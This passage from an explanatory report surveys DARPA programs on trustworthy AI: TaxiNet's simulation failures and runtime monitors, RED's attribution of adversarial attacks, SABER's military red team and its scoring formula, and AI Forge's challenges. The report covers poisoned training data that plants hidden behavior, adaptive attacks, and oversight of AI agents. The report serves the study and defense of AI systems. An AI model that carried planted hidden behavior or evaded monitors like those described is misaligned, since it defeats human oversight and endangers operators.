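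Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to test Boeing's requirement that the plane stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. To pass, the plane had to get that close in the first 10 seconds of a 30-second run and stay there. The researchers at Berkeley began without knowing which images Boeing had used for training, so they couldn't target known gaps. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the plane's starting position, up to 8 meters to the side and 30 degrees off course.

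TaxiNet passed only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% the plane left the runway. The researchers found that dim light explained the poor results in the early morning, and that the plane veered off the runway at about 1,450 meters, where another runway crossed and hid the markings.

Clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the network did badly in bright light at 2 or 3 p.m. but very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. They repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. They also reran the failed tests using the plane's true position in place of the network's estimates. The plane passed every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

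The team then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions:

| Version | Training images | Runs passed | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| General | Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | Same conditions, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialized | Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

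Some of this improvement probably comes from training on the same range of conditions as the test. But the specialized version did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the general version further with added pictures of the intersection, and its pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that a 14% failure rate was clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

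Simulation can reveal failures, but it can't prove that none remain. Researchers who attempt such a proof have to simplify the problem first. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the plane's possible positions into a limited number of states and treats TaxiNet as choosing among them. The main difficulty is describing the camera and the network mathematically, because light, weather and camera faults change the images in many ways. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead analyzes the rest of the system to derive what must be true of the network for the plane to remain safe.

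The network also varied between studies, so a result for one version can't be assumed to hold for another. The 2023 work on assumptions describes a TaxiNet with 24 layers, whereas *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers.

### Monitoring the network in operation

Cofer's team accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and tried to keep that from endangering the aircraft. It added monitors that independently estimate the plane's distance from the centerline. The preferred monitor uses GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, the system switches to conventional image processing that looks for the painted line. If both are unavailable, it relies on inertial sensors, which track movement from the last good position.

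A separate program uses the chosen estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The choice depends on where the plane is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids needless stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses the result to decide whether the plane can recover from a slow or halt command.

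To test this, the team deliberately trained a poor network, using only morning images, and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitors intervened and kept the plane safe, as they did with a network trained on afternoon images and run at noon. Cofer gave no failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

Cofer also raised the possible objection that the monitors and the backup might be as hard to verify as the network. Taxiing is a favorable case because a plane on the ground can stop. For the program's second phase, the team worked on collision avoidance in flight, where the plane can't stop, and added a conventional avoidance function as the backup.

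### Revising the safety case

Traditional assurance cases are supposed to stay fixed. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), if engineers have to change the argument after a system enters service, people usually conclude that the argument was invalid to begin with. This approach doesn't suit a system whose behavior or surroundings may change. An earlier article with the same title (2020) proposed a safety case that could justify confidence in such a system while it operates.

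In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connected the argument to measurements taken while the system is in use, again with taxiing as the example. Suppose engineers assumed that a plane would stray more than 1.5 meters from the centerline once in 1,000 trips, but records show that it did so five times in 1,000. They would raise their estimate of the risk and might have to tighten the monitors or restrict when the system can run. The method depends on noticing small departures before one becomes an accident.

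Work on the taxiing problem continued after the program's planned end in 2022. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines monitoring with statistical analysis to help meet the European aviation regulator's guidelines for machine learning. Boeing (2025) has since tested automatic taxiing and called the first tests a "steppingstone" to more complex airports, but it is unclear whether that system draws on TaxiNet. Newer AI has also made assurance harder. *Wanted*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports a search for ways to trust robots that take instructions in ordinary language, for which current assurance methods are inadequate.

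### Accidents and attacks

Fremont and colleagues distinguished the failures they found from the kind that GARD addressed. They argued that shadows and runway intersections could easily occur in real life, unlike adversarial examples made by changing individual pixels. GARD made the same distinction when it excluded ordinary noise.

If 0.5% of simulated runs leave the runway, engineers can estimate the danger by asking how often the conditions in those runs arise. But that failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose the conditions, because the attacker needs only one set that works.

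Assured Autonomy's methods were closer to GARD's than its aims were. In one experiment, the Berkeley team used a search program that learned from each run where TaxiNet was likely to fail. After about 1,200 runs, it was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 meters, around the intersection, about 79% of the time. The search was much like an attacker's, except that it was limited to realistic conditions. Retraining on the failures resembles adversarial training. The monitors might also help against an attack, since a pattern painted on the runway could fool both the network and the image-processing monitor but wouldn't affect the GPS estimate. However, an attacker could interfere with GPS instead.

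DARPA's documents don't separate the subjects completely. The technical sections of the XAI solicitation don't mention adversarial attacks, but IHMC's researchers wanted users to explore how someone can "spoof" a neural network. The Assured Autonomy briefing stated the goal of guaranteeing safety "in adversarial environments". Its example was an unmanned ship trailing a vessel that tries to escape, so the adversary was maneuvering, not doctoring the ship's camera images. DARPA's notice of the solicitation, posted three days later, referred only to safety and performance.

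GARD's scope also overlapped with that of Assured Autonomy. Although DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD, it wanted GARD systems to withstand the disturbances of real-world operation, and it allowed bidders to study defenses for systems with substantial autonomy. Research on protecting self-driving vehicles could therefore have fit either program.

At least one institution, Georgia Tech, worked on both XAI and GARD, first on Raytheon BBN's team and later on Intel's. Berkeley led an XAI team and received Assured Autonomy funding for the TaxiNet study. No contractor appears to have worked on both Assured Autonomy and GARD, but the announcements from DARPA and Intel name only about half of GARD's roughly 15 partners. Large universities have many research groups, so these links don't show that the same people, or their results, moved from one program to the next.

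## RED and SABER: tracing attacks and testing military systems

DARPA wanted GARD's defenses to keep a model accurate under attack. It wanted Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) to provide information about the attackers. Researchers would start with a doctored image or other suspicious item and work out its attack toolchain, the tools and steps used to produce it.

DARPA opened RED on July 1, 2020, and gave researchers until July 30 to respond, according to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*. RED used DARPA's AI Exploration route, so the projects were small. Another call under the same parent announcement, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)*, limited each award to $1 million, and RED's limit was probably the same.

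RED covered fake images, video, audio and text as well as attacks on machine learning, according to DARPA's program page, *RED*. In DARPA's example, someone changes the identity of a person in a video before an intelligence analyst sees it. This attack targets the analyst, so there may be no machine learning model to defend.

The toolchain can give clues about who made the video. DARPA reasoned that an attacker who had slightly modified a public tool must have some skill, and that one whose methods resembled nothing known might be highly skilled and well funded. But these clues can mislead, because a capable attacker could use an ordinary public tool to avoid standing out. DARPA also expected some toolchains to include tools for hiding the deception.

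In RED's first phase, researchers would write algorithms to identify toolchains. In the second, they would build large databases of toolchains, so that an investigator could compare a new attack with old ones.

### How to identify an attack from an image

Different attack programs change an image's pixels in different patterns. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, a 2023 paper, describes a test of whether software can tell these patterns apart. When the researchers gave their classifier the exact changes, it identified the attack with almost perfect accuracy. It could also recover the limit the attacker had set on the size of the changes.

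An investigator normally has only the altered image, so can't find the changes by subtracting the original. The researchers therefore used simple signal processing to estimate the changes, without assuming any particular attack. Using these estimates, which they called fingerprints, the classifier identified the right attack 84.49% of the time. Most of the errors thus came from the estimation step, and better estimates should reduce them. However, a classifier like this can only choose among the attacks it was trained on, so it would struggle with a new tool, and DARPA thought new tools might point to the most capable attackers.

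Other researchers have tried to recover different parts of the toolchain. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), Goebel, Bunk and colleagues used statistical traces in the pixels to estimate an attack's settings. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) is about identifying features of the model used to design an attack. That model may not be the target, because attackers often develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

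### Different attackers can leave the same traces

In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by three things: their knowledge of the model, the changes they can make and their goal. They proved that, for simple linear models, an investigator who knows any two of these still can't deduce the third from an attack. Some value of the third will always make the observed attack the attacker's best choice.

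Their experiments show the same problem. The software looks for a hypothetical attacker who would have produced the observed attacks. On linear models with 16 input variables, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. But it scored only 0.40 for recovering what the attacker knew and 0.30 for what the attacker wanted, on a scale where 0 means no better than the initial guess. On slightly more complex models, it did much better and recovered the attacker's aims almost exactly.

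A wrong guess about the attacker can still help a defender. Defenses designed against the hypothetical attackers gave about 90–100% of the improvement that defenders would have gained from knowing the real ones. The models were simple, and the defender knew the general form of the attacker's calculations, but the results suggest that RED's research may be more useful for choosing a defense than for identifying an attacker.

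RED should have ended in about spring 2022 if its projects started on time and took the usual 18 months. That May, DOT&E's *RED* (2022) still described the program's aims in the present tense and listed Bruce Draper as project lead. It is unclear whether the planned databases were ever used.

### SABER's teams and exercises

DARPA opened SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, in March 2025. By then, researchers had published many attacks on AI, but mostly under laboratory conditions, with direct control over a model's inputs and full knowledge of how it worked. DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treated those results as an upper limit on what an enemy could do in the field. Changes in light, weather and viewing angle can spoil an attack. The printed patches in APRICOT,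 for example, seldom fooled even an undefended detector.

SABER aims to build a red team, a group that plays the adversary, as an example for others to follow. Nathaniel Bastian, the program manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers had concentrated too much on the AI model itself. An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that trains the model. He added that companies were testing chatbots and other generative AI this way, which SABER excludes, but not the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

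Three groups take part:

- Contractors develop the attacks. Several work on individual techniques, and one combines everyone's work into a toolkit.
- Research teams that already work for DARPA or other agencies lend their vehicles and drones and help with the experiments.
- A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and measures the effects.

The program lasts 24 months, with four months of preparation, two exercises of nine months each and two months to wrap up. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the opening experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline.

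In the ground exercise, a vehicle drives itself cross-country to a destination while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. DARPA told bidders to budget for trips to Seattle for this exercise. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. In the other exercise, at West Point, New York, drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. They use AI partly so that they can continue a mission if jamming cuts off contact with the operator.

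The red team may use physical, cyber or electronic means, but the attack has to work through the AI. For example, the team may corrupt what a vehicle's AI perceives so that it steers badly, but may not hack the steering directly. DARPA planned not to give the red team passwords or copies of the models in advance. It later told bidders that the experiments would compare different levels of access, including full knowledge of the model.

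### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA's measure, AI red team effectiveness, is

1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, which DARPA will convert to a scale from 0 to 1 after seeing the baseline results. The θs are weights for how much each quantity matters. They add up to one, according to slides that Bastian (2025) presented under the same title as the solicitation. A higher score is better for the attackers.

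Suppose the weights are equal, T is 0.8 and C is 0.7. An attack that leaves the vehicle with 90% of its normal speed scores 1.25. An attack that takes as long and costs as much but leaves only 50% scores 1.5, which is 20% higher.

DARPA wants gains of 10% over the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth. With time and cost unchanged in this example, the attacks would have to cut the vehicle's speed to about 68%, 50% and 21% of normal. The red team could also reach the 20% target without slowing the vehicle any further, by reducing T to 0.6 and C to 0.5. Counting such reductions as gains is reasonable up to a point, since an enemy is more likely to use a quick, cheap attack.

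With equal weights, though, the formula can rank a useless attack above a successful one. An attack that has no effect, takes no time and costs nothing scores 3, while one that stops the vehicle completely, with T at 0.8 and C at 0.7, scores 2. Giving performance a much heavier weight fixes this. If P has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the useless attack scores 1.25 and the successful one about 6.7. DARPA plans to set the weights to suit each exercise, and its evaluators would presumably throw out an attack that did nothing. But the choice of weights could determine whether the red team meets its targets.

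Another problem with Bastian's slides is that, for the drones, they use the mission failure rate to measure performance under attack but the success rate to measure normal performance. P would then rise as the attacks succeeded, and the red team's score would fall. The solicitation's definition avoids this by using the same measure of performance both times.

SABER's targets also share a weakness with GARD's improvement ratio, because both depend on how good the baseline is. If existing tools barely affect the vehicle in the first experiment, a 40% gain may still leave the red team with a weak attack.

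### How SABER differs from GARD

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Defenses, and software for testing them | A red team and its attack toolkit |
| What it tests | General models for images, audio and video | Autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years |
| New attacks | Barred, except for adapting published ones to the tests | The contractors' main job |
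| Cyber and electronic means | Excluded | Included if they work through the AI |
| Builders and testers | Separate | One government team both carries out attacks and evaluates them |
| Length | 48 months | 24 months |
| Publication | Free public tools | Only with DARPA's approval |

DARPA wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER "is not interested in defense" when asked whether the program would also fund defenses. Making the vehicles and drones more robust is out of scope, although the red team will share what it learns with their developers. News coverage has blurred this point. The title of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) refers to defense, but the article describes a contract to develop attack techniques. SABER may well lead to better defenses, but they will have to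 be built outside the program.

The restrictions on publication and access will probably also change who can do the work. Universities developed most of GARD's algorithms. SABER's lead contractors must be US organizations that can handle information classified as Secret, and anyone attending the exercises needs a clearance. People without a clearance can do some of the research between exercises, but outsiders won't be able to check the results the way Tramèr and colleagues checked published defenses.

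SABER also differs from GARD in giving the government team two roles. Its measure applies to the whole red team, so the government team will grade work it took part in. DARPA may assign the two roles to different organizations within the government team. Average speed is also hard to exaggerate, though estimates of time and cost leave more room for judgment.

GARD's software appears briefly in SABER's planning. On a slide about gaps in red-teaming, Bastian cited the website of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that GARD extended. He also wrote there that no adequate tools exist for military red teams working under operational conditions, so he evidently thought tools like GARD's were not enough.

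### SABER's contracts and progress

DARPA has awarded at least three SABER contracts:

- BAE Systems: $3.9 million, dated February 1, 2026, according to DARPA's award notice (2026).
- Lockheed Martin: up to $4.7 million, from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also records 51 bids.
- Kitware: $4 million over two years. Kitware (2026) announced the award on May 4 and is leading work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

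Together these come to about $12.6 million, less than the $17.2 million DARPA requested for GARD in 2020 alone. None of the announcements identifies the contractor that will combine the tools.

The three companies are not among GARD's known contractors, though that list is incomplete. Kitware did take part in XAI from 2017, according to Kitware (2023).

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, so the February contracts suggest a delay of about three months. If February 2026 was the program's first month, the ground exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. After two final months, the program would end on January 31, 2028, the same day as Lockheed Martin's contract. These dates are inferences, and Kitware may have started later than the others.

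On that schedule, the red team should have held its first three experiments by the end of November 2026, including the one with the 20% target. DARPA does not appear to have released any results. Given the restrictions on publication, the lack of results is weak evidence of how the experiments went.

### AI Forge

While SABER was getting under way, DARPA was also planning AI Forge, a single program on several of the older programs' subjects. It covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that set out the research problems, notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a DARPA-led program on these three subjects.

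DARPA prepared the report after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA argued in the report that companies neglect some problems important to national security because solving them brings no quick profit. The program is supposed to give university researchers access to the companies' most advanced models and enough computing power to study them.

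The June 2026 report has five challenges on adversarial robustness:

- Poisoned training data: DARPA considers it probably impossible to check all the data behind a model trained on much of the internet, and a small number of doctored files can plant hidden behavior. It wants ways to limit the influence of suspect data, and tests that reveal the effects even when nobody can find the files.
- Attackers that adapt: an AI attacker can probe a system thousands of times a second and learn from each response. Defenses should adjust too, and make attacks more expensive without making the system unusable.
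- Groups of AI agents: the group should be able to finish its task after an attacker takes over some of its members, and to find and isolate them.
- Systems that keep learning: a system has to distinguish a real change in its surroundings from data that an attacker has planted, and to unlearn bad data without starting its training again.
- Measurement: officials need standard tests whose results are credible enough to decide whether a system goes into use.

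GARD had already covered poisoned data and measurement, so DARPA evidently didn't regard either problem as solved. The challenge on adapting attackers addresses a weakness in GARD's design, its reliance on published attacks. DARPA also included systems that keep learning, the subject of its earlier Lifelong Learning Machines program, from which GARD had partly grown.

The other two subjects, interpretability and control, resemble the concerns of XAI and Assured Autonomy. On interpretability, DARPA warns that automatically generated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful to the model, leading people to trust the model too much. It wants the explanations checked continuously, whereas the XAI solicitation accepted plausible reasons that might not be the model's own. On control, DARPA asks for ways to correct an AI agent while it is working and for test results that can support an assurance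 case.

Projects are to be much shorter than GARD's. They will last up to a year and receive $750,000 to $3 million, possibly more, according to program manager Matthew Marge's letter in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. DARPA asked each interested university for a single response by June 22, 2026, and received nearly 130. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles the selection.

By the fall, the website that GovSignals runs for the program already listed nine challenges instead of the original fifteen, and it had added a fourth subject, AI assurance. One of the assurance challenges is to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, which was also the purpose of Assured Autonomy. Only two robustness challenges remain. One is to withstand attackers who adapt, and the other is to keep a system secure and available during an attack and restore it afterward.

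The program has defined research faster than it has funded it. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first application cycle has closed, and the organizers said they would publish the next schedule on October 23.
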